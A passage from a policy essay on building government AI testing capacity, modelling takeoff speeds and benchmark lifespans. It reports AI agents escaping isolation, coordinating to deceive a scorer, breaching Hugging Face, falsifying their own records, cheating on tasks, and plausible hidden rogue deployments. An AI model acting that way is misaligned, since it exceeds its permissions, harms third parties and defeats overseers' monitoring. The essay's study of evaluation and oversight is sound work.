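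The first joint British and American test followed that autumn, when the two institutes examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October. They tested its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, tried to break its safeguards, and published their findings in November. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* calls the findings preliminary, because the testers had limited time and resources, and warns that the smaller differences between models might fall within the margin of error. The next joint test, of OpenAI's o1, was much quicker to arrange. The model came out on 5 December, six weeks after the Claude model, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

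So the British needed about eight months to begin testing unreleased models, and the Americans somewhat less than a year. Twenty-four months is too pessimistic an estimate of the time to a first test, but it is more reasonable for a body that can test several dangers thoroughly, keep secrets and rely on a legal right to do its work. In November 2024, 17 months after the task force began, the British government had only set out plans to give AISI a basis in law. That fits Winter and Bullock's assumption about how long such institutions take to build.

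Recruitment is slow partly because of pay. AISI's staff, other than its senior leaders, can earn at most £145,000 a year, and The New York Times found that many had turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars. Vetting slows recruitment further. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that the lengthy security clearance process can keep experts without many years of residence in Britain from sharing what they know in classified settings. In the United States, about 250 prospective employees of the government's cybersecurity agency were waiting for clearance in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). The agency was trying to rebuild after cuts the year before, so clearance can delay even a long-established institution.

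A testing body also needs a secure place to work, since it handles unreleased models and detailed information about how people could misuse them. An early batch of AISI job adverts, carried by Wired-Gov, included one for a chief information security officer who would build a security team. The institute later divided its staff into groups that see only what their work requires, and gave each AI company and testing exercise a code name.

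### Does a shorter build time weaken the case?

The history weakens the case for building early only in a slow takeoff, where a government that can build in 8 months has less reason to hurry than one that needs 24. But a late starter would be in time there anyway. In a fast takeoff with T at 6 months and D at 2, a late starter has only 4 months to build, which is too short whether B is 24, 12 or 8 months. The British had a promising team after 11 weeks, but not yet a testing programme.

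If a government could cut B to 3 months, it could wait for the sign and still get its warning in a fast takeoff. The average advantage of building now would then fall from 3.8 − h to 0.6 − h, so a fairly small risk of false reassurance would cancel it.

*Building AI surge capacity* (2025), from LawAI, where Winter and Bullock work, proposes ways for the American government to do something like this by bringing outside experts into short-term service during a crisis, when days matter and ordinary federal hiring takes months. It argues that keeping hundreds of specialists permanently on competitive salaries would cost too much, and that federal pay limits would probably prevent it anyway. This is a serious alternative to a large standing institute. But a surge can be fast only if somebody has already chosen the experts, cleared them and agreed terms with their employers, so it is better understood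 as a cheaper way to build early than as a way to wait.

Contracting has the same limitation. In February 2025 the American institute chose Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, as the first outside body to test models on its behalf. Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to spend time and money on their own facilities, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Scale is probably right, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. The planned tests covered subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and coding, so they would not have replaced a team that knew about weapons. Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluators only weeks after pledging to admit them, but it used a consulting firm that already existed.

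A shorter build time also helps the case by making it more likely that the early builder finishes before the sign appears. So far we have assumed that it always does, but suppose the sign comes 12 months from now. With B at 24 months, a government that starts today will not be ready until a year after the sign, which is far too late for a fast takeoff. It has paid for the capacity without getting the warning, and the average advantage drops to −0.2 − h, even if the half-built institute delivers all its other uses. With B at 8 or 12 months, it finishes in time and the advantage returns to 3.8 − h.

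If a fast takeoff is a year away, building early provides a warning that waiting would not, as long as B is between 4 and 16 months. The time to a first test in both countries falls inside that range, but the time to a mature institution with its own powers may not. This is a reason to get a modest team testing quickly and add the rest later.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation gives both governments the same T, which assumes that they notice the first clear sign of danger at the same time. In practice, a government without testers may notice it later or have to take a developer's word for it. The assumption therefore makes waiting look better than it is, particularly in a slow takeoff, where the late builder did as well as it did only because it started on time.

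The model also makes every warning worth either 10 units or nothing, whereas real testers find some dangers in hours and others only after weeks. If quick tests during a very fast takeoff caught enough of the obvious dangers to be worth 2 units, and someone acted on the results within days, the advantage of building now in that row would rise from −1 − h to 1 − h. Building now would then win at all three speeds as long as h was below 1, which would make the claim that speed doesn't matter much easier to defend.

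T might depend on the warning itself. If a test result persuades developers to pause, the pause leaves more time for the next test. But a result showing that an AI system is very good at AI research might persuade a rival to hurry.

The model also assumes that capacity, once built, lasts. The American institute has lost staff. AP reported that in April 2026 its director was out within days of being hired, and that the replacement resigned after a few months. A government may pay for two years of building and find that the staff have gone by the time the sign comes. Treating C as a single payment therefore understates the cost of keeping the option open, and a neglected institute may give no warning.

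The values of u and h probably also vary with takeoff speed. A misleading test result may do more damage when there is no time to correct it. The cost doesn't account for who does the work, though skilled people are scarcer than money.

Finally, the calculation is for a single government starting from nothing, which describes Britain in June 2023 better than any large country today. AISI, CAISI and METR already exist, and a government without testers might borrow some of their results. For most decisions in late 2026, B is the time needed to train another team or add another kind of test, and u is what that addition can do that the existing bodies cannot. Both are likely to be smaller than for a first institute, so a government deciding whether to fund AISI's next hundred staff would need to estimate them afresh.

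## What testing bodies can still do when there is no warning

The worked model includes the other uses of evaluation capacity only as an assumed value of 1 unit. They matter most in a very fast takeoff, when thorough tests finish too late. A testing body could still investigate incidents, test safeguards and repairs to them, and check the AI models that do safety research. It could also help to verify an agreement to slow AI development, supply evidence to lawmakers, or provide experts whom a government could consult the same day. Some of these uses take hours and others take years, so a takeoff lasting weeks would leave time for only some of them.

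The best recent evidence concerns investigation, because OpenAI let outsiders study its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers store and share AI models. The agents that attacked it were copies of two OpenAI models, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack. It had turned off some safeguards to see the full extent of their abilities, and had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another.

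*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents came to share a message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets have no solution of the kind the instructions require, so many agents had impossible tasks. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct answers anyway. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had found the answers, so they organised projects to deceive it. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scorer worked.

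Hugging Face noticed the attack by an autonomous AI agent before OpenAI did. On 16 July it disclosed that it had contained the attack, though it did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and OpenAI staff connected it to the attack the next day. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model.

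Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI's August technical report gives the details. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced an alarm to the same kind of test that later led to the breach, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after a system failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI closed the routes they had used and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents found another route the next day.

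### What outsiders found in six days

On 29 July, OpenAI reached an agreement with METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control. METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt joined them under contract to METR. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they worked there for six days in all. They published their findings on 26 August. They had already done some of the preparation. The day before the agreement, METR had published the questions that such an investigation should answer, and six of the seven questions in the agreement closely resembled them.

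The extra visits changed the findings. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. In their first report, on 1 August, they drew no confident conclusions. By the second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity. The final set of about 1,300 covered a little over 90%.

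The investigators discovered only on their last visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent appeared to run one command while it ran another. Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the investigators found this on the second-to-last day, so a two-day investigation would have missed it. The falsifications they found were small, obvious experiments meant for the automated scorer. But the agents altered the same records that a human would read, and the investigators could not rule out subtler falsifications.

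Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. OpenAI supplied the investigation with about $400,000 of computing credits for free. The agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The agents' reports were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", Greenblatt wrote in a post quoted by the magazine Mother Jones. The investigators ran short of time and had little chance to read the results of three of their twelve searches through the full set.

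The agents that did the reading were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it had lied to them, but admit they might have missed it. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious submission to Hugging Face as something harmless. They still say the work would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

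The agreement imposed other limits. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators could not run the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They also agreed to leave out how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. Those findings would be especially useful to anyone trying to prevent the next breach.

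### Would an investigation help in a takeoff of weeks?

The first message on the main board was posted on 8 July, and the investigators published their report 49 days later, on 26 August. If a six-week takeoff had begun with that message, the report would have come out a week after the takeoff ended.

Investigating took up less than half of those 49 days, though. Three weeks passed before there was an agreement, and the last ten days went on writing, feedback and redactions. That left 18 days, from the first visit to the end of the last, and the investigators were on site for six of them. A team already inside the company, with complete records from the start, might have had its main findings in a week.

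A week could be soon enough to matter. When OpenAI dealt with the failed system in early July, its incident response leaders did not realise that the message board existed or how significant it was. Someone who read the agents' messages that week might have explained it to them before the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. Material left over from an incident can also cause trouble within days. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found what the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the system that OpenAI had tried to secure.

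In a very fast takeoff, an investigation could help people who are still making decisions. They could learn which models took part and which systems they can no longer trust. Investigators are much less likely to explain the agents' behavior in time for anyone to train the next model differently.

Investigators also need the agents to be fairly bad at hiding. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that agents inside the leading developers could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not yet hide a large one from an active investigation by the company, but METR expected more robust ones to become substantially more plausible within months. Cotra thinks that within about six months agents will probably be able to keep a persistent one hidden, and she isn't sure that people will get another warning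 as clear as July's before it is too late. If these forecasts are right, a finding of "nothing suspicious" will be less reliable in week 5 of a takeoff than in week 1.

Investigators also need someone to tell them that an incident has happened. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that AI labs may not always report the incidents they identify. In July an outside victim could raise the alarm, but a takeoff inside one company might have no outside victim.

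### Testing repairs, and testing AI researchers

OpenAI's early July repair held for about a day after testing resumed. Testers are needed to find the next route before agents do, which is much harder than closing the routes agents have already used. In an exercise that METR published in October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to spot misbehaving agents inside the company, and found new vulnerabilities. In March, METR had published a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic.

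Three weeks of testing would take up half of a six-week takeoff, but testers can help before they finish. AISI needed only about six hours to get past a new model's safeguards, and testers can report each weakness to the engineers on the day they find it. Once the engineers fix it, the same testers can attack the repaired safeguards. The testers need access to the system as it actually runs, and the engineers need time for repairs, which may be scarce at a company that is racing. Testing safeguards this way holds up better in a fast takeoff than most other uses of testing, although a more capable model may get past safeguards that held the previous one.

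In a takeoff, AI systems would probably also do most of the research on making their successors safe, because people would be too slow. The investigators at OpenAI were already in a similar position, depending on a model they had reason to distrust. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, warns that the situation could get even worse if a model with harmful tendencies took full charge of developing more advanced ones.

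Testers can check such a model by giving it records of an incident that people already understand. The July transcripts would suit this well, because the investigators know that an early search for deception overlooked the falsified records. The test would measure what share of serious events the model misses, and whether it misses more when the offender is a copy of itself. If it misses 30%, having a second model with the same miss rate read the same records could reduce that to 9%, but only if the two make unrelated mistakes. A second copy of the same model would probably miss many of the same events.

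Evaluators who had prepared a test like this could run it in days. They would do better to check a model thoroughly before takeoff and keep it to examine the work of later models, even though it would be weaker than they are. A longer written review would come too late. METR's review of what Anthropic's August risk report said about automated research appeared on 5 November, more than nine weeks after the end of August. No test like this can rule out that a model behaves well only until the stakes are high enough.

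### Verifying a slowdown

A company or country that slows down will want to know whether its rivals are doing the same. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. IFP suggests one form of pacing, in which policymakers would specify in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. A developer that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move people and computing power into safety research or into spreading existing AI. IFP thinks AI could still improve much faster this way than it does today.

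Testing bodies could measure whether a developer had reached a threshold, but they could not tell whether a rival was secretly training another model without ways to monitor chips and data centres. IFP wants CAISI and industry to lead a consortium that would develop this monitoring technology, provide places to test it, and coordinate the construction of a data centre whose use outsiders could fully verify. It also recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare for verification, which it says would create "option value for international cooperation".

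Nobody could build this equipment in six weeks, or negotiate the treaty that would use it. In a very fast takeoff, the equipment helps only if it already exists and something pauses the takeoff. It might then help a great deal, because a company that has paused will be under pressure to restart if it can't tell whether its rivals have paused too.

### Evidence for laws, and experts to call

Lawmakers need evidence early enough to pass a law before takeoff. Within days of OpenAI disclosing the July breach, six House members from both parties proposed mandatory independent security audits for the most powerful models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*. A separate bill, the Kill Switch Act, would let federal authorities halt a model. In September, Senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI that a Senate subcommittee planned to investigate the company.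 But according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026), the chance of any AI safety law passing before the November election may be remote.

The audit bill came about a month before the investigators' report, so the breach itself deserves more credit for the bill than the investigation does. The investigation added a more accurate and more worrying account of the agents' motives. Cotra had at first assumed that they wanted to steal the answers. After the report, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI wrote that "the goal wasn't just to cheat, but to hide it", in an article quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026). The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) listed Cotra among the speakers for 16 September, and METR's president gave the Senate written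 testimony on 30 September. The testimony came five weeks after the report, which is fast for a legislature but would use up most of a six-week takeoff.

Officials can get advice much faster than they can get a law passed. An expert who has studied a developer's models could explain within an hour what a test result means and which of the company's claims to doubt. But the expert must be available and, preferably, have practised. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes exercises in April and June 2025 built around a fast-moving loss of control at an AI lab. The exercises showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind the abilities of current and near-future models.

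Arnold and Llerena point out that no American agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate an incident like July's. IFP recommends giving CAISI at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its present budget, and the authority to advise senior officials directly. Expert advice is the one thing a testing body could still usefully provide even if takeoff took only days. But the experts would mostly be guessing if they couldn't see inside the company, and officials could use their advice only if they had the power to act on it.

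### A six-week takeoff, with and without evaluators

In the most worrying scenarios IFP considers, AI could make jumps every week, or even every day, as large as the one Anthropic's Claude Mythos made in hacking. Suppose one company's AI systems take over nearly all of its research, and each week brings a jump of that size. After six weeks, the newest model is far beyond any human researcher. Nobody predicted this, and a full round of testing and response takes seven weeks.

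In two hypothetical worlds, the company's leaders are equally careful, the law gives the government no power to stop them, and agents begin to misuse the company's computers in week 3. In the first, outside evaluators already work in the company. They have automated tests ready, an older model they have checked for use as an analyst, and the phone number of an official who knows them. In the second, the company has good engineers, but neither it nor the government has experienced testers.

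| Week | With evaluation capacity | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests show within days how much better the new model is at AI research, and an evaluator calls the official | Staff notice that their work is going faster, and the government hears rumours |
| 2 | Testers find a gap in the system that monitors agents, engineers close it, and the testers attack it again | The gap stays open |
| 3 | Agents misuse the computers, the monitoring catches some of it, and evaluators have a rough account three days later | Agents misuse the computers, and nobody notices |
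| 4 | The account implicates the model that does the safety research, so the company gives that work to the older model | An engineer notices something odd, and the company looks for outside help |
| 5 | The leaders consider a pause, with a partial list of what is wrong | The leaders consider a pause while the outsiders are still asking for records |
| 6 | After a pause, evaluators test the repairs; without one, they are testing last week's model when the takeoff ends | After a pause, nobody can say when it is safe to restart; without one, the takeoff ends |

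Some of these timings come from July, when the investigators arrived at OpenAI eight days after its public disclosure and produced their first report about three days later. That report was inconclusive, so the leaders in the first world would have to act on weak evidence in week 4.

If the company pauses in week 5, the evaluators can finish the investigation, test whether the repairs work, and tell the government and rival companies what they have found. In the second world, people have to assemble the same expertise during the pause, while the company loses money every day.

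If they don't pause, the first world keeps only two advantages. It closed a gap in week 2, and a better-understood model did the safety research from week 4. Either advantage could determine whether the final system is safe, or neither might matter, because nobody knows how well an older model could supervise much stronger ones.

The example favors evaluators because the agents in week 3 leave traces. If the agents hid those traces, the evaluators would report in week 4 that they had found nothing, and the company would keep using the compromised model with more confidence than it would have had without evaluators. The first world, with evaluators, would then probably be more dangerous than the second.

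### When each use pays off

| Use | What it needs most | How long it takes | When the benefit comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for law | Published findings and a willing legislature | Months or years | Before takeoff |
| Testing and repairing safeguards | Access to the working system, and engineers with time | Hours to three weeks a round | Before and during takeoff |
| Checking AI researchers | Records of incidents that people already understand | Days, if the test is ready | During takeoff |
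| Experts on call | Practice, and a view inside the company | Hours | During takeoff |
| Investigating an incident | Complete records that the agents have not altered | Days for a rough account, weeks for a reliable one | Partly during takeoff, but mostly if it stops |
| Verifying an agreement | Monitoring equipment, and an agreement to verify | Probably years to prepare | Only if takeoff stops |

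In the worked model, building early is worthwhile in a very fast takeoff only if u, the value of the other uses, is more than 2 + h, where h is the average harm from misleading tests. Suppose the 1 unit of benefits assumed earlier consists of 0.6 units before takeoff and 0.4 during it. Suppose also that evaluators add another 4 units if the takeoff stops, and let p be the chance that it does. Then u is 1 + 4p. If testing never misleads anyone, h is 0 and building early is worthwhile when p is above 25%. If h is 1, p must be above 50%.

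These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but they show how much depends on whether a very fast takeoff can stop. It might stop because a company runs short of chips or an accident frightens its leaders. The start date also matters. If takeoff began next month, lawmakers would have no time to use the evidence and engineers would have little time for repairs, so most of the 0.6 would disappear. If all of it disappeared, p would have to be above 40% even if testing did no harm.

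## Which parts of the capacity last and which go out of date

In the six-week example, the evaluators could measure the new model within days because they had tests ready. If those tests had been a year old, the model might have passed them all, and the evaluators would have learned only that its abilities exceeded what the tests could measure. The argument from option value therefore depends on how long each part of evaluation capacity stays useful, and the parts lose value at very different rates.

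### Tests last about a year

In July 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of about 50 mathematics problems. The best score at launch was about 5%. (Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a question on a forecasting market, gives 6.25%, or three problems out of 48.) GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, according to its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, 14 months after the release, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% and declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and the test no longer shows how good they are.

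OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions, but this access doesn't appear to have raised its scores. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. Faulty problems were a bigger issue. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the tier's problems and removed another seven, together almost two in five.

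SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024, lasted about 18 months. In February 2026 OpenAI said the set had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% had checks that rejected correct solutions. Some of the problems had also appeared in frontier models' training data.

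Test environments can go out of date even faster. AISI built a 32-step simulated attack on a small company network, called "The Last Ones". Early in 2026, the best model completed an average of 16 steps. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32. By May, it had done so in six out of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three out of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

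AISI then spent five months on a much harder network called Zero Energy, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two models had broken through in every completed run. They succeeded the first time AISI used the network, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

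The result has limits, because nobody was defending the network and a mistake in setting up a router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). AISI can still use Zero Energy to see which other companies' models have caught up with OpenAI's, because the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed it every time. But it was never useful as a test of how far the best models can go.

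Like AISI, another group of researchers expected its test to last longer. The test measures how well models answer questions without writing out their reasoning first. Using data up to April 2026, the group predicted that models could handle questions that take a person seven minutes by 2028, and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model at probably 15 to 40 minutes already, and close to saturating the group's questions.

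### Why faster progress shortens a test's life

In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) offer a simple model of how tests lose value. Let θ be a question's difficulty, c the ability of the best models, and z, from 0 to 1, the extent to which the question has leaked or developers have trained for it. The question's power to distinguish between models is φ(θ − c)(1 − z), where φ is a curve that peaks at zero and falls away on both sides, so evaluators learn as little from a question that every model fails as from one that every model passes. The test's validity, B, is the sum of these values across all questions, weighted by importance. The random error in a score is proportional to 1/B, so halving B doubles the error.

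We can roughly estimate how long a task stays informative by measuring its difficulty as the time it takes a human. Suppose a task is informative while its length is between four times and a quarter of the longest task the best model can do. Ability has to double four times to cross that range. At the recent pace of about one doubling every four months, that takes 16 months, which is close to what happened to Tier 4 and SWE-bench Verified. The fourfold limits are a guess, so the match may be partly luck. If a takeoff brought a doubling every month, the same task would stay informative for four months.

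If model capability doubled every month, an evaluation could be out of date before it was finished. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy. In that time, models would become 32 times more capable, so a network that was four times too hard when work began would be eight times too easy when it was ready. More money would help only if it made building faster or let designers plan for models much further in the future.

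### METR's tasks run out, and its method survives

METR's best-known measurement is a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

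Measuring a model's time horizon requires some tasks the model can't do. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks were meant to take 16 hours or more. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that when METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the plausible range ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

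In June, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) reported three results, one for each way of counting the cheating.

| How METR counted attempts with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
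| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, because OpenAI's other test scores and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far beyond its rivals. METR's staff knew enough to give a useful answer even though their measurement tool had failed.

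In November METR published new measurements that add much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The best models now manage tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, managed tasks of about 30 seconds. So the basic method has worked across a nearly 5,000-fold range of task lengths, though METR has had to keep replacing the tasks.

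### What a science of measurement would supply

Replacing tasks isn't enough. A test must also be valid, meaning that it measures what people use it to judge. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's tasks are contrived and that its human times come from a small, biased sample. METR agrees that its tasks are tidier than real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is growing. That gap matters a lot because takeoff depends on research ability rather than on tidy programming tasks.

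METR's new open-ended tasks partly address the complaint. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Reliability means getting much the same answer when you measure again. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs on FrontierMath Tier 4, but eight different problems in total. Changing the tasks can change results much more. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, though the models hadn't changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

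Elicitation needs standards because a model's score depends on how many tokens (pieces of words) it may use. AISI's narrower hacking tests allow 2.5 million tokens per task, and without that limit models would succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. A standard could require evaluators to report scores at several token limits, so that readers can see whether the model's score was still rising at the highest one.

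Results from different laboratories are comparable only if the laboratories record the same choices. Carro and colleagues list those choices and also advise against using an AI model to mark answers from models in its own family, since models tend to give their own answers higher marks.

Evaluators also have to state their uncertainty, including the kinds that the usual statistics leave out. METR's interval of 5 to 40 hours for Sol accounts for chance variation in the tasks and runs it used, but not for the choice of how to count cheating, which could move the estimate to 71 hours or past 270. Publishing all three figures was therefore more honest than publishing only the usual one with its interval.

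These standards don't depend on how capable today's models are, so they should outlast any particular test. Automatic scoring may be an exception. It worked well when models simply tried to solve the task, but it works less well when they recognise that they are being tested or look for ways to fool the scorer.

### What joint tests have shown

Government institutes have tried out shared methods in three published joint exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what all ten member institutes did in them. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Singapore and the United Kingdom led a 2025 exercise on AI agents. Kenya's researchers built tasks for it on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test data into Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model.

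The exercises show that institutes can divide up a test and that skill can spread between them. Kenya, for example, moved from labelling data in one exercise to designing tasks in a later one. The exercises don't show that each institute could repeat the work alone. Adan and colleagues argue that to do so, an evaluator needs freedom of judgement, the means to run and repeat tests, and enough continuity to carry on when new models appear. An institute that relies on another's computers for a single exercise gains some skill but not a lasting ability to test.

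The joint exercises offer little evidence about much more capable systems. The one on agents took place before any model had completed AISI's 32-step network. METR's time horizon and AISI's simulated networks provide better evidence, since both remained usable for testing stronger models after their makers built harder tasks.

### The rising cost of a thorough test

Running Zero Energy was cheap. A median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, so a dozen runs cost roughly $2,000 or $5,000, depending on the model. Most of the expense is in building the test and in the work around the runs. METR says its roughly 1,000 runs for one model should take about a day, but breakdowns, faulty tasks and checks for cheating extend this to at least one or two weeks.

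Some newer tests also cost more to run. METR let each model spend up to $10,000 per run on a test that compares what AI and humans must spend to achieve the same improvement, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Cottier (2025) explains in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that models now do better the more computing they use, and estimates that thorough, timely testing might cost millions of dollars a year.

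Paying people to attempt tasks for comparison with AI may become the largest cost. METR assumed a wage of $150 an hour in its spending test. At that rate, one person's attempt costs $2,400 for a 16-hour task, $6,000 for a week-long task and about $300,000 for a year-long task. Having three people attempt each of 50 year-long tasks would cost $45 million and take a year, which rules it out during a takeoff. METR already relies on experts' estimates for some tasks and would have to rely on them much more often.

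Esposito and Zhang assume, without measuring it, that the cost of writing a good question rises faster and faster as models improve. This assumption is plausible. They also show that private companies are likely to spend too little on good tests, because a company that makes one pays the whole cost but captures only a fraction of the benefit. This is a reason for governments to fund tests, even ones that soon go out of date.

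Expensive tests of the best models can still be worth buying because they give some warning of what many more people will soon be able to afford. Cottier estimates that the price of a given level of ability falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year. Even at the slowest rate, an attack that costs $429 today would cost about $48 next year.

### People, rights and trust

Evaluators' skills have stayed useful longer than the tests they wrote. The field is too young for anyone to know how long those skills last, but five years seems a reasonable guess if the evaluators stay, and turnover at the American institute shows that they may not. A takeoff could also make their skills obsolete, because AI systems far better than humans at research would presumably design better tests than METR's staff do. People would then have to decide which of those tests to trust.

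A legal right to test can last for decades unless its wording ties it to one technology, as happened with the American law on home taping. A right to test any frontier model would go out of date more slowly than a duty to pass a named test.

Trust builds slowly through ordinary dealings, and a single serious leak or cover-up could undo years of it. OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about Sol that depended on confidential information. METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, and such experience makes the next agreement easier. Being open about mistakes also helps, as when METR published a correction to its figures in March 2026 and AISI disclosed the router error.

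| Part of the capacity | Useful life at the pace of 2026 | If ability doubled every month |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and tasks | 12 to 18 months | About four months |
| Test environments | From nothing to about a year | Possibly out of date before completion |
| Methods | Several years, with repairs | Until nobody can score the answers reliably |
| Trained people | Perhaps five years, if they stay | Until AI designs better tests than they do |
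| Legal rights | Decades, if well worded | Much the same |
| Trust | Until somebody breaks it | Much the same, with less time to rebuild it |

### A yearly test suite against a five-year team

Suppose a government wants an up-to-date set of tests every year for five years. It could pay contractors $6 million a year to build each one from scratch. Or it could spend $10 million on recruiting, vetting and training a team whose skill lasts five years. The team then needs only $3 million for each new set, salaries included, because it knows what went wrong with the last one. (We have made up all these figures.)

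Over five years, the contractors cost $30 million and the team costs $25 million. The team is more expensive after three sets, at $19 million against $18 million, but cheaper from the fourth onwards. If AI speeds up in the fifth year and each set then lasts only four months, the government needs seven sets in total. The contractors then cost $42 million and the team $31 million, so faster progress more than doubles the saving from using the team.

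This depends on the team staying together. If its members leave every two years, the government has to recruit and train three times in five years, and the total cost rises to $45 million, 50% more than the contractors would cost. Raising testers' pay to keep them could easily be worth more than adding another set of tests.

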